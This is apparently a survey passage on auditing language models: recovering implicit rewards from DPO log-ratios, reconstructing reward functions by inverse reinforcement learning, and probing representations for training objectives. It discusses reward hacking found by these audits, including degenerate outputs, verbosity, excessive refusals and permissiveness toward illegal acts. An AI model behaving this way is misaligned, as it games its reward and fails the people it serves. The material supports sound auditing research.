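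In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example. They trained Pythia-1B to prefer Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start, over other orderings of the points. On new graphs, its implicit reward picked out the correct route 99.3% of the time. The model never generated a correct route itself, so its samples would not have shown what it had learned to favour.

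### What the constant hides

Because each prompt has its own unknown constant, an auditor cannot tell which prompts earned more reward overall. If the reward model scored every answer about medicine 5 points higher than any answer about cooking, the auditor could not detect this from a fully trained model. The auditor could learn that long recipes scored better than short ones, and that cautious medical answers scored better than confident ones, but not how recipes compared with medical answers.

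The constant, β log Z(x), is also the highest value of the objective any model could reach on that prompt. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates it by sampling responses from the reference model, scoring them and averaging exp(r/β). An outsider without the scores cannot make this estimate.

An auditor who knew the reward of one response per prompt could calculate the constant β log Z(x). In mathematics, for example, the auditor may know that a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. For any wrong answer, the formula then reduces to β log Z(x) = −β log(π/π_ref). If half of the reference model's answers are correct and β = 0.1, training to completion makes each wrong answer about 11,000 times less likely, so the constant is 0.93.

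### Preference training and reinforcement learning

An outsider may not know whether a developer used DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods give the same model under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the language model can express the same set of rewards, the optimal model is attainable and optimisation is exact. The implicit reward is then also the same, so comparing the models cannot show which method the developer used.

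Outside these conditions, the result depends on the method as well as on people's preferences. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with unlimited data, RLHF can outperform DPO if the language model cannot represent the optimal policy, and DPO can outperform RLHF if the reward model cannot represent the true reward. With limited data, DPO can need far more comparisons than learning the reward separately when only a few features affect the reward. In the paper's example, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. Learning the reward separately can reduce the error to roughly k log d / n, where k is the number of features that matter. If 5 features out of 1,000 matter, that is about 35/n instead of 1,000/n, ignoring constants. DPO's implicit reward may therefore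 reflect people's preferences less accurately than a separate reward model trained on the same comparisons.

Yang and colleagues argue that RLHF and DPO are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response in each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly for the reward to overcome. DPO can then lower its loss while the model still favours the rejected response. This problem matters less to an auditor than to a developer who wants the model to favour the preferred response, because the formula for reward differences holds whichever response the reference model favoured. Yang and colleagues also cite a finding by Fisch and others that DPO's implicit rewards can overfit and grow towards infinity. In that case, the size of a recovered reward difference would be unreliable even with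 the correct β.

### Any fine-tuned model fits some reward

A recovered reward does not show that anyone used a reward in training. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out that any fine-tuned language model is optimal for some reward with a KL penalty toward the reference model. If we define the reward for a trained model π as r = β log(π/π_ref), then π_ref · exp(r/β) equals π, the normalizing constant Z(x) equals 1, and π is the optimum. This works for any positive β, as long as the reference model gives a positive probability to everything the trained model might write.

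Mitchell and colleagues applied this to Vicuna, a chatbot made by training Meta's Llama on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Vicuna was trained only to imitate, but it still has a well-defined implicit reward. They used this reward to approximate a larger chatbot by combining the log-ratio from a small Vicuna with a larger Llama base model.

In the pancake example, supervised fine-tuning on 20% short, 30% medium and 50% long recipes would give the same probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 if it fitted the data exactly. Even rounding a model's weights to save memory would produce an implicit reward. So the implicit reward by itself is only another description of how the model changed. It resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanation that an agent is rewarded for doing whatever it does.

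Some theorists go further and treat imitation as learning a reward. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) derive the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning as a special case of learning an implicit reward, using a particular measure of distance between the model's behaviour and the demonstrations. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), others have shown something similar for ordinary next-token prediction, assuming the training text is close to optimal. This may be a useful way to think about imitation, but it makes an implicit reward even weaker evidence that the developer used a reward function.

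### When a recovered reward is evidence of more

The best reply to this objection is that some rewards can be described much more briefly than a list of log-ratios. A list with a separate number for every response can describe any change, whereas a rule such as "0.1 for every extra 100 words" has only one adjustable number and could easily be wrong. If an auditor fits such a rule on some prompts and the rule predicts how probabilities changed on others, the rule has captured a regularity that the formula did not guarantee.

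Comparing the two models can also help distinguish reinforcement learning from imitation. With β = 0.1, this rule predicts that each extra 100 words makes a recipe 2.7 times as likely relative to the reference model, so 1,200-word recipes should gain about 400 times as much as 600-word ones. Supervised fine-tuning on recipes of about 600 words would make 600-word recipes more common but 1,200-word ones probably rarer.

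Swamy and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect simple rewards after reinforcement learning. They suggest that, on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one, reinforcement learning often works better than DPO because it searches only among models that are optimal for relatively simple rewards. They present this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, so it supports the expectation of simple rewards but doesn't prove it.

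A short reward could still come from a different model's training. If another chatbot trained to maximise length wrote the 20,000 recipes, a model that imitated them well would show the same pattern. The auditor would then have found the other chatbot's reward, not one that this developer used.

Success on new prompts is weaker evidence if the reward is not short. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of a collection of writing samples. Its score on a test of long-form writing rose from 74.7 to 83.1. They then used reinforcement learning on prompts from the other half. When the reward was the fine-tuned model's own log-probabilities, the score rose to 84.5. Adding a weighted log-ratio between the fine-tuned and original models raised it to 86.3. They did not use the log-ratio alone, partly because it becomes unstable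 when the original model's probability is tiny. Part of this reward therefore came from comparing models before and after pure imitation, and it was still useful on new prompts. But the reward is not a short rule, such as one about length, because computing it requires two entire networks.

### New wordings and new subjects

Testing a reward on new responses is also difficult because a model's log-ratios may not follow the meaning of what it was trained to prefer. Razin and colleagues compared implicit rewards with ordinary reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Both started from the same language models and used the same data and loss.

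In one experiment, the models learned to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. The ordinary reward models and the implicit rewards both ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers rephrased the answers, the ordinary reward models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor who tested only the rephrased answers would have concluded that training had rewarded disagreement.

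This happens because the implicit reward depends on specific tokens. Raising the probability of one way of agreeing can lower the probability of other ways of agreeing that were likely in the same place, and lowering the probability of one way of disagreeing can raise the probability of others. In a simplified case with one-token answers and fixed internal representations, Razin and colleagues prove that training never improves the ranking of unseen answers above chance.

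Results on more realistic data were less extreme. The table shows average accuracy for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters after training on general chat preferences.

| Test responses | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75% | 65% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |

Implicit rewards did better on unfamiliar subjects, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. These models learned from preference pairs, so the figures may not carry over to models trained by reinforcement learning, which uses scores for many of the model's own responses. With either kind of training, an auditor checking whether agreement was rewarded would do better to compare the total probability of many agreeing answers with that of many disagreeing ones than to rely on one sentence of each.

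## Experiments that reconstruct the reward of a trained language model

An auditor needs the models' probabilities to use the log-ratio formula, which gives a separate number for each response. Since 2024, several groups have instead tried to learn a general reward function from the text that models write before and after reinforcement learning. They trained the models themselves, so they could compare the reward functions they inferred with the true reward. But they also knew the true reward from the start, and some of the experiments partly relied on this knowledge.

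### Learning a reward from pairs of responses

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward model. They then tried to reconstruct the classifier's scores with maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning, which builds on Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule.

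Their reward function takes the base model's internal representation of a response o, a list of numbers h(o), and turns it into a score:

R(o) = w · h(o) + b.

The reconstruction changes only the weights w and the constant b. Each data point pairs a response o⁺ from the trained model with a response o⁻ from the base model. If x = R(o⁺) − R(o⁻), the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when x is negative. Ranking a pair correctly by 3 points gives a loss of −3, and ranking it wrongly by 3 points gives a loss of 6. The main experiments replaced the factor of 2 with 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one.

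Joselowitz and colleagues tested the result on 500 online comments, half of them toxic. They report that the reconstructed rewards classified 84.15% of comments correctly for the 70M model and 88.52% for the 410M model. The breakdown in their appendix implies lower figures:

| Comments classified correctly | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 99.2% | 74.0% |
| Toxic | 50.0% | 95.2% |
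| Average | 74.6% | 84.6% |

These figures measure agreement with the labels on the comments. A faithful reconstruction should agree with the true reward model, even where that model is wrong. The 410M reconstruction agreed with the true reward model on 72.0% of the comments. On another 14.6%, it matched the label and the true reward model did not, which is good for a toxicity detector but an error for a reconstruction. One failed reconstruction, which called every comment non-toxic, agreed with the true reward model 64.2% of the time.

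The choice of pairs also largely determined the result. Each pair matched a non-toxic response from the trained model with a toxic one from the base model, so any reward that separated the two had to separate non-toxic text from toxic text. If an investigator paired cautious recipes from the recipe model, which was rewarded for length, with reckless ones from the base model, the same procedure would return a reward for caution. The investigator would need pairs that were not selected this way to find that training had favoured longer recipes.

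The trained model's outputs did have some influence. The failed reconstruction came from a model whose reinforcement learning had barely reduced its toxicity, so its responses contained little information about the reward. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such failures to diagnose poor training. An outsider would find this difficult, because a reconstruction can also fail when the training worked well but rewarded something else.

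### How much the pairs leave open

Joselowitz and colleagues kept a separate reward function from each of 60 rounds of fitting. For the 70M model, eight of these classified comments about equally well but scored them very differently. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others gave large rewards to non-toxic text. The team considers this variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. However, an auditor who wants to know which reward the developer used faces the familiar problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

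Five of the same researchers later tried to measure this ambiguity. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, again with a toxicity classifier as the reward model. For each prompt, they compared a continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model with one from the base model.

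The reward is again a weighted sum of features of the response, R(o) = θ · φ(o). At the outset, every weight in θ has an average of zero and the same uncertainty. The method then updates the weights by assuming that the trained model's response beats the base model's with probability

σ( α [R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)] ),

where α is a fixed constant. Afterwards, each weight has its own average and standard deviation. If a feature often differs between the two models' responses, the data narrow down its weight. If it never differs, the data give no information about the weight, which stays as uncertain as it was at the start.

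Bou and colleagues summarise the spread by the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which in their approximation is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. A lower value means fewer reward functions remain plausible. They split the pairs into five rounds and used the result of each round as the starting point for the next. For Llama 3.2 1B, the log-determinant was −196 after fitting in a single round and −897 after five rounds.

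This reduction is large because it is summed over many weights. Llama 3.2 1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, so the standard deviation of a typical weight fell by only about 16%. The predictions did not improve. The reward from the single round picked the trained model's response in 76.0% of pairs, compared with 75.2% for the reward from five rounds. In exact Bayesian inference, five rounds give the same result as one round on all the same data, so the extra narrowing must have come from additional pairs or from the approximation.

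A narrow spread also doesn't show that the answer is right, because the method is limited to rewards of the assumed form. Here the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features that depends only on the response. Assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the prompt removes the unknown constant for each prompt, but it also rules out a reward that favours long answers to some questions and short answers to others, unless the response itself reveals the question. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward is restrictive and that poor features can hide what the training rewarded.

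They also used the spread to flag text for which the reconstructed reward may be unreliable. After they inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, ranking responses by the reward's uncertainty put an affected response above a clean one 86–88% of the time, compared with 55–58% for a toxicity classifier. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this uncertainty and a response's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the mathematics, because the variance of the reward in a linear model is Σ σᵢ²φᵢ², which grows as the features move away from their average, whatever the model has learned. The measure is probably useful for spotting unusual text, but the correlation is weak evidence that it captures ambiguity about the reward.

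But an accuracy of about 75% on pairs isn't necessarily poor. In the pancake example, even someone who knew the exact reward would pick the trained model's answer in only about 70% of random pairs (counting ties as half), because the two models often write the same answer or the less likely one.

### Recovering the log-ratio from samples

An investigator can measure the log-ratio without seeing any probabilities by guessing which model wrote a response. Suppose the investigator has a long pancake recipe and a short one, and knows that one came from the trained model and the other from the reference model. Using the probabilities from the earlier pancake example, the probability that the trained model wrote the long one and the reference model the short one is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The long recipe is therefore the trained model's with probability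 0.25/0.29 ≈ 86%. The log-ratios of the two recipes differ by 1.83, and σ(1.83) is also 86%. A network that learns to make these guesses as well as possible must therefore learn the differences between log-ratios.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, call this approach contrastive inverse reinforcement learning. Their reward network sees a prompt x, one response y⁺ from the trained model and K responses y₁⁻, …, y_K⁻ from the base model. Its loss is

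−log( exp R(x,y⁺) / [ exp R(x,y⁺) + Σ exp R(x,yⱼ⁻) ] ).

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct response. With the default K = 4, a network that scores all five responses equally has a loss of log 5 ≈ 1.61. The loss falls as the score of the trained model's response rises above the others. If training reached its optimum, R is the reward divided by β, up to an unknown constant for each prompt.

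Beigi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with five different reward models and tried to reconstruct each one. They report a correlation of 0.89 with the true reward. In their detailed results, the rank correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 and averaged 0.865. The reconstructed and true rewards agreed on which of two responses was better 84% to 88% of the time. About 91% of the responses in one reward's top tenth were also in the other's. This overlap matters because a flaw in a reward does the most damage among the responses it scores highest. For one reward model, increasing the number of training pairs from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, but doubling that to 100,000 did not help.

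These results are more informative than the accuracy figures for toxicity because they compare the reconstruction directly with the true reward. The method also needs no labels describing what the reward was for. However, the loss does not determine how scores for different prompts compare, so a high correlation across prompts would depend partly on constants that the loss leaves undetermined.

The method would also return a reward for a model trained only by imitation. Beigi and colleagues' comparison with the true reward supports only the conclusion that the method can reconstruct a reward function when the investigator already knows that training used one. It does not establish what goal the model learned, although they describe the method as recovering the objective that a model has "internalized".

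### Training another model on the recovered reward

If a reconstructed reward is accurate, training the base model on it should reproduce the trained model. All four studies in this section use a version of this check.

Joselowitz and colleagues measured how often their models wrote toxic text before training, after training on the true reward, and after training on the reconstructed one:

| Model | Before | True reward | Reconstructed reward |
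|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The 70M result is more convincing than the 410M result. Even the true reward lowered the 410M model's toxicity by only about 1.5 percentage points, so there was little effect for the reconstructed reward to reproduce.

The check can also catch errors that accuracy on pairs misses. When Bou and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on the reward from the first of their five rounds, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", an example of reward hacking (raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the reward). Training on the rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. A reward fitted to existing responses may give high scores to text that neither original model would write, and reinforcement learning is good at finding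 such text.

Beigi and colleagues started from a base model with an average true reward of 2.15. Training on the true reward raised this to 4.55, and training on the reconstructed reward raised it to 4.41. When GPT-4 compared the two trained models' responses, it preferred those from the model trained on the reconstructed reward 48.1% of the time, close to an even split. The result was less favourable on KL divergence from the model trained on the true reward, which was 0.046 for the base model and still 0.024 for the model trained on the reconstructed reward.

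They also ran DPO with the trained model's responses as the preferred ones and the base model's as the rejected ones. This did slightly better, with a true reward of 4.52 and a preference rate of 49.6%, so copying a model's behaviour doesn't require an explicit account of its reward. Passing the check shows that the reconstructed reward contains enough information to retrain the same base model with the same algorithm and the same kind of prompts. However, Skalse and colleagues showed that rewards that pass such a test can still lead to very different behaviour in a new environment.

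### Splitting a reward into features

A reward network is almost as difficult to read as the language model it describes. Beigi and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The network's last step is linear, so its score splits in the same way:

R(x,y) ≈ Σ ωᵢfᵢ(x,y) + c.

Here fᵢ measures how active feature i is, and ωᵢ measures how much that feature adds to or subtracts from the score. To label a feature, they collected the passages that activated it most and asked GPT-4o what the passages had in common.

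To find the features responsible for reward hacking, the researchers took responses known to score highly for bad reasons and calculated how much each feature contributed to the scores. They flagged a feature if its average contribution was positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level. For a reward that favoured long answers, they found 22 features, including eight for verbose elaboration, six for restating the same point and five for unnecessary caveats. For a reward that encouraged too many refusals, they found 19, including features for refusal phrases and hedging.

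The flagged features distinguished hacked responses from ordinary ones fairly well. For the length-biased reward, their combined contribution ranked the hacked response higher 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple rule. The team also retrained a model with a penalty on the flagged features, which reduced its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% and left its refusals of harmful ones about the same.

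Beigi and colleagues write that the method found these patterns without anyone specifying what to look for. But it did receive examples of the relevant kind of hacking. They estimate that it needs 100 to 500 examples and acknowledge that this limits its use for hacking that nobody anticipated. An auditor without examples could still list the features with the largest effect on the score. For the recipe model, the list might well include verbosity, but the auditor would need to know what the developer wanted to decide whether that is a flaw.

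### Searching for objectives in plain language

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, look for descriptions directly. Their method, Obj-Disco, uses a series of checkpoints from reinforcement learning, typically four or five. It builds up a list of objectives one at a time:

1. It samples 100 prompts and keeps the 25 for which the current list explains the reward worst.
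2. A language model reads responses to these prompts from successive checkpoints and proposes objectives, such as "increase response length and verbosity".
3. A second model call scores responses on each proposed objective from 0 to 1. A regression then fits the true reward to these scores, and the method selects the objective that most reduces the error.
4. The objective joins the list if several language models score it similarly and its average score follows a smooth trend during training.

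The search is greedy, meaning that it adds whichever objective helps most at each step and doesn't go back to reconsider earlier choices.

The regression in the third step requires the actual reward of every response, so Obj-Disco cannot recover a hidden reward. It can still explain a reward that the investigator already has, which is useful to developers because they often train on reward models they can run but do not understand. An outsider auditing a commercial model would not have the scores and usually would not have the checkpoints either.

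In one set of tests, Chen and colleagues built a reward from three known objectives, such as thoroughness and clarity. In others, they used open-source reward models. They trained new models on the objectives that Obj-Disco found, then divided the new models' average true reward by that of the original trained model. The ratio was consistently above 90%, which is the basis for the claim that Obj-Disco captures more than 90% of reward behaviour. However, this ratio depends on the base model's reward before training. If a base model scored 0.8 and the original training raised this to 0.9, the base model would already reach 89% without any training on the discovered objectives.

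Human judges found a smaller advantage. Sixteen participants saw a response from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four others, making 480 choices in total.

| Source of the chosen response | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives | 35.6% |
| Model trained on objectives proposed in a single step | 27.1% |
| Base model | 20.6% |
| Model trained on objectives from repeated filtering | 16.7% |

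Obj-Disco's lead over each alternative was statistically significant, but participants still chose another response almost two-thirds of the time. In a second study, 20 participants read examples of how responses changed during training and tried to pick the matching objective from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time with examples chosen by Obj-Disco and 25.5% of the time with random examples, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

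Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on conversations that included harmful requests, using an open-source reward model meant to promote helpfulness. One run of Obj-Disco explained the reward mainly by specific advice, with a weight of 0.35, and longer answers, with 0.27. It also found "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", with a weight of 0.08, an incentive one would not expect from the reward model's name. The team read the trained model's responses and confirmed that it showed the behaviours Obj-Disco had identified.

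Obj-Disco found some kind of harmful objective in 58.8% of 34 runs. Asking a language model for all the objectives at once never found one. Choosing from 15 objectives prepared in advance found one in 44.1% of runs, which was not significantly worse than Obj-Disco. The runs were also inconsistent. Another run on the same reward included "reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities", almost the opposite of the objective above, although its weight was only 0.03. It is therefore better to treat a single run's list as hypotheses to check.

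Intermediate checkpoints seem to help. In a small comparison, the full method found harmful objectives in three of four runs, while a version that saw only the base and final models found them in one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related pattern among auditing agents. An agent that looked only at the first and last checkpoints could tell that reward hacking existed, because it was obvious by the end. The successful agents compared checkpoints in between to narrow down when the behaviour began. This evidence comes from only four cases, most involving visible habits of wording or structure.

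Chen and colleagues also applied Obj-Disco to supervised fine-tuning, using how well the model predicted the training examples as the reward. Obj-Disco returned objectives such as solving mathematical problems more accurately. A readable list of objectives therefore doesn't show that the developer trained the model by reinforcement learning.

### What a blind test would require

The four methods differ most in what the investigators supplied besides the models:

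| Study | Information supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Which responses were toxic | One reward function per round of fitting |
| Bou and colleagues | Prompts from a toxicity collection and a linear form for the reward | A distribution over reward functions |
| Beigi and colleagues | For the reward, only prompts; for the hacking features, known examples of hacking | A reward network split into features |
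| Chen and colleagues | The true reward of each response | A weighted list of objectives |

The contrastive method of Beigi and colleagues comes closest to what an outside auditor could do, since its first stage needs only prompts and samples from both models. Even in this case, the researchers knew that the model had been trained with reinforcement learning and which model it started from.

In a blind test, one team would train the models and keep the rewards secret. A second team would receive the models, choose its own prompts and use every response it sampled, without sorting them by a suspected objective. It would not have reward scores, examples of reward hacking or the value of β. Some of the models should be trained only by imitation, so that the second team would also have to determine whether a model was trained on a reward at all.

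The investigators would then have to commit to testable predictions. For the recipe model, they might predict that a long recipe with few steps would score higher than a short one with many. The first team could check this against the true reward model, using responses in which length, number of steps and safety warnings are no longer correlated. These checks should include cases where the reward model makes mistakes, because the investigators could not predict those mistakes just from a general idea of what a good recipe looks like.

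The test also needs a comparison with the guesses of someone who sees the prompts but neither model. Bou and colleagues used prompts from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts, and anyone who knew this could probably guess that the reward involved toxicity.

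## Whether representations show which objective a network was trained on

The researchers who reconstructed rewards already knew that their models had been trained with reinforcement learning. An auditor may first have to find out what kind of objective a network was trained on, such as predicting the next word or earning a reward. To test whether a network's internals show this, researchers have trained networks on different objectives and compared their representations, the lists of activations that a network produces for each input. Most of these networks are small, and many classify images instead of writing text.

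### Measuring similarity

A probe is a small classifier that takes a representation and predicts a property, such as whether a sentence's main verb is in the past tense. If it predicts well on new sentences, the representation contains that information.

Comparing two networks directly is harder. The twelfth unit in one network has no particular relation to the twelfth unit in another, and the networks may have different numbers of units. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gets round this by comparing how the two networks arrange the same set of inputs. Let X hold the first network's activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, and let Y hold the second network's. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version of CKA, as Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) give it in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, is

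CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose two networks with one unit each are given photographs of a cat, a dog and a car. The first network's activations (X) are 1, 1 and −2, and the second's (Y) are −10, −10 and 20. Then YᵀX = −60, and CKA is 3,600 / (6 × 600) = 1, because both networks separate the car from the animals and the differences in scale and sign don't affect CKA. A third network with activations of 1, −2 and 1 groups the cat with the car, and its CKA with the first network is 9/36 = 0.25. The score depends on the inputs as well as the networks, so two networks can score as similar on photographs of animals and different on satellite images.

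### Naming the learning rule

Neuroscientists want to know what rule the brain uses to change its connections as it learns. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) studied this problem using 1,056 artificial networks trained with four known rules. Two were standard methods, stochastic gradient descent with momentum and Adam. The other two, feedback alignment and information alignment, send errors back through a separate set of weights, which may be more plausible for a brain. They trained networks with each rule on 22 combinations of task and architecture, with 12 settings of batch size and random seed for each combination.

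At 21 points during training, one study recorded summary statistics for each layer, such as the median weight and the overall size of the activations. It then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to identify from these statistics which of four learning rules a network was trained with. The classifier made few mistakes on new networks, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, and did only slightly worse on architectures that were not in its training data.

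Nayebi and colleagues set out to identify learning rules, and the same rule can serve many objectives. Three of their four tasks used labelled examples, and the fourth was self-supervised, meaning that the network learned from images without labels. When they left out one task at a time, the classifier did worst on the self-supervised networks and on a group of much smaller ones, so the objective probably changes the statistics too.

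The method needs hundreds of labeled networks, with checkpoints from throughout training. A classifier trained on checkpoints from one third of the training period did worse on checkpoints from the other two thirds. Later researchers have instead trained classifiers on the final weights of many fine-tuned language models.

### Odd objectives and ordinary probe scores

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, changed the objective while keeping the text and architecture the same. They pretrained BERT, an early language model from Google, on 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia with five objectives:

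- predict hidden words, which is BERT's usual objective
- detect words that have been shuffled or replaced
- predict only the first character of a hidden word
- add up the character codes of a hidden word and predict the remainder after dividing by 5 (for "cat", 99 + 97 + 116 = 312, which leaves 2)
- predict a number from 0 to 4 that the researchers assigned at random

They then ran nine probes on each model. The table shows the accuracy of four of them, in per cent.

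| Objective | Sentence length | Main phrases | Swapped neighbouring words | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words | 96.0 | 76.9 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| Shuffled or replaced words | 92.9 | 83.6 | 91.3 | 87.8 |
| First character | 93.7 | 81.1 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Character codes | 92.9 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 88.7 |
| Random number | 95.0 | 71.4 | 68.9 | 72.1 |

The tense probe did as well on the model trained to do arithmetic on character codes as on the ordinary one. Alajrami and Aletras conclude that training data and model size may matter more than the objective. If so, an auditor would learn little about the objective from a model's knowledge of grammar.

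The scores vary more than this conclusion suggests. The model trained on the random objective did clearly worse on several probes, and the model trained to detect shuffled words was the best at spotting swapped neighbours, a task close to its training. These gaps are much larger than the reported spread over three runs, though those runs appear to repeat only the probe, not the pretraining. The pattern also depends on model size. In a smaller, eight-layer BERT, the random objective scored 86.1% on tense and the usual one 85.9%. The sentence-length probe is of little use at any size, since it reached 92.5% on an untrained BERT in earlier work.

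Probes also test only whether information is present. Two networks can both encode a verb's tense and still differ greatly in which sentences they represent as similar. A direct comparison of their representations, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), could detect that difference.

### Finding a known network by comparison

Neuroscientists sometimes argue that the brain works like whichever artificial network best matches its activity. Han and colleagues tested this reasoning by replacing the brain with a network whose architecture they knew. They compared it with six candidates, including one with the same architecture but, in most cases, a different random seed. All the networks had learned from the same images, so the experiment tested whether such comparisons can identify a network's architecture, not its training objective.

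One common method uses linear regression to predict each unit of the target network from a candidate network's activations. For several layers, this method picked the wrong architecture. It matched some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, to CORnet-S, which has them. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gave the right architecture the highest score, but some other architectures scored nearly as high. Natural photographs separated the candidates better than images of texture and noise did.

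The team then removed the exact match from the candidates and asked only whether the target belonged to the convolutional or the transformer family. CKA showed no significant difference between the two families for 7 of the 18 layers tested in one convolutional network and 7 of the 24 in one transformer. An auditor trying to identify an objective would usually face this harder problem, because the candidates are unlikely to include the developer's exact objective.

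*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik and colleagues, 2024) compared training objectives using 64 existing vision models and 23 sets of images. Some models had learned to classify labelled images, some were self-supervised, and some had learned from images paired with text. When Ciernik and colleagues mapped the models by how similar their representations were, the image-text models and most of the self-supervised ones formed separate clusters. Architecture and size produced no obvious clusters. The clustering by objective contrasts with a hypothesis by Huh and others that capable models converge on a shared representation whatever their objective.

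In these models, the training objective was correlated with the training data. Only image-text models had trained on the very largest datasets, and every model trained on the ImageNet-21k dataset was a supervised classifier. The researchers also typically took representations from a different kind of layer for each objective. Any of these differences could have produced the clusters, so the clusters don't establish that the objective can be read from the representation.

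The "consistency" in the title refers only to whether pairs of models that are relatively similar on one set of images are also relatively similar on another. The average correlation of these similarities between sets was 0.756. It was highest for pairs of self-supervised models and lowest for pairs of one image-text model and one supervised model, so an auditor who relied on a single set of images could misjudge how those two kinds of model are related.

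### The same objective with a different seed

Two networks trained on the same objective will have different representations if they start from different random weights or see their training examples in a different order. A difference between networks trained on different objectives is therefore weak evidence of the objective unless it is larger than this variation.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. On pairs in which the subject and object trade places, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The models that failed seem to have learned that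 sentences with the same words mean the same thing.

These differences are visible inside the models. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) selected the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on a wider group of such tests. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and measured the combined model's accuracy on ordinary sentences. Joining two models from the same group barely reduced accuracy, but joining models from different groups reduced it considerably when the join was in the last quarter of the network. CKA also separated the groups in those layers.

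Brown and colleagues knew the groups in advance and did not try to discover them from the representations alone. Still, an auditor who found two such groups without knowing their history could easily conclude that the developer had used two objectives.

The size of this run-to-run variation differs between models, so an auditor cannot rely on a figure measured on another model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) covers 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on one task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Part of this comes from the limited number of test questions. With unlimited questions, the estimated standard deviations are 0.21 and 2.08, a tenfold difference. Developers usually release only one copy of a model, so an outsider cannot measure the variation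 directly.

### Prediction, feedback or both

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the representations of small GPT-style models trained on different objectives. The models had two hidden layers and were trained on an artificial language. One learned to predict the next token, another learned from feedback whether a sentence was grammatical, and a third did both. To compare two models, the researchers measured how differently each model represented every pair of sentences, then correlated the two sets of measurements. They also trained the prediction model and the feedback model ten times each, using different seeds.

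| Models compared | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, different seeds | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Feedback, different seeds | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prediction and feedback | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Combined and prediction | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Combined and feedback | 0.36 | 0.54 |

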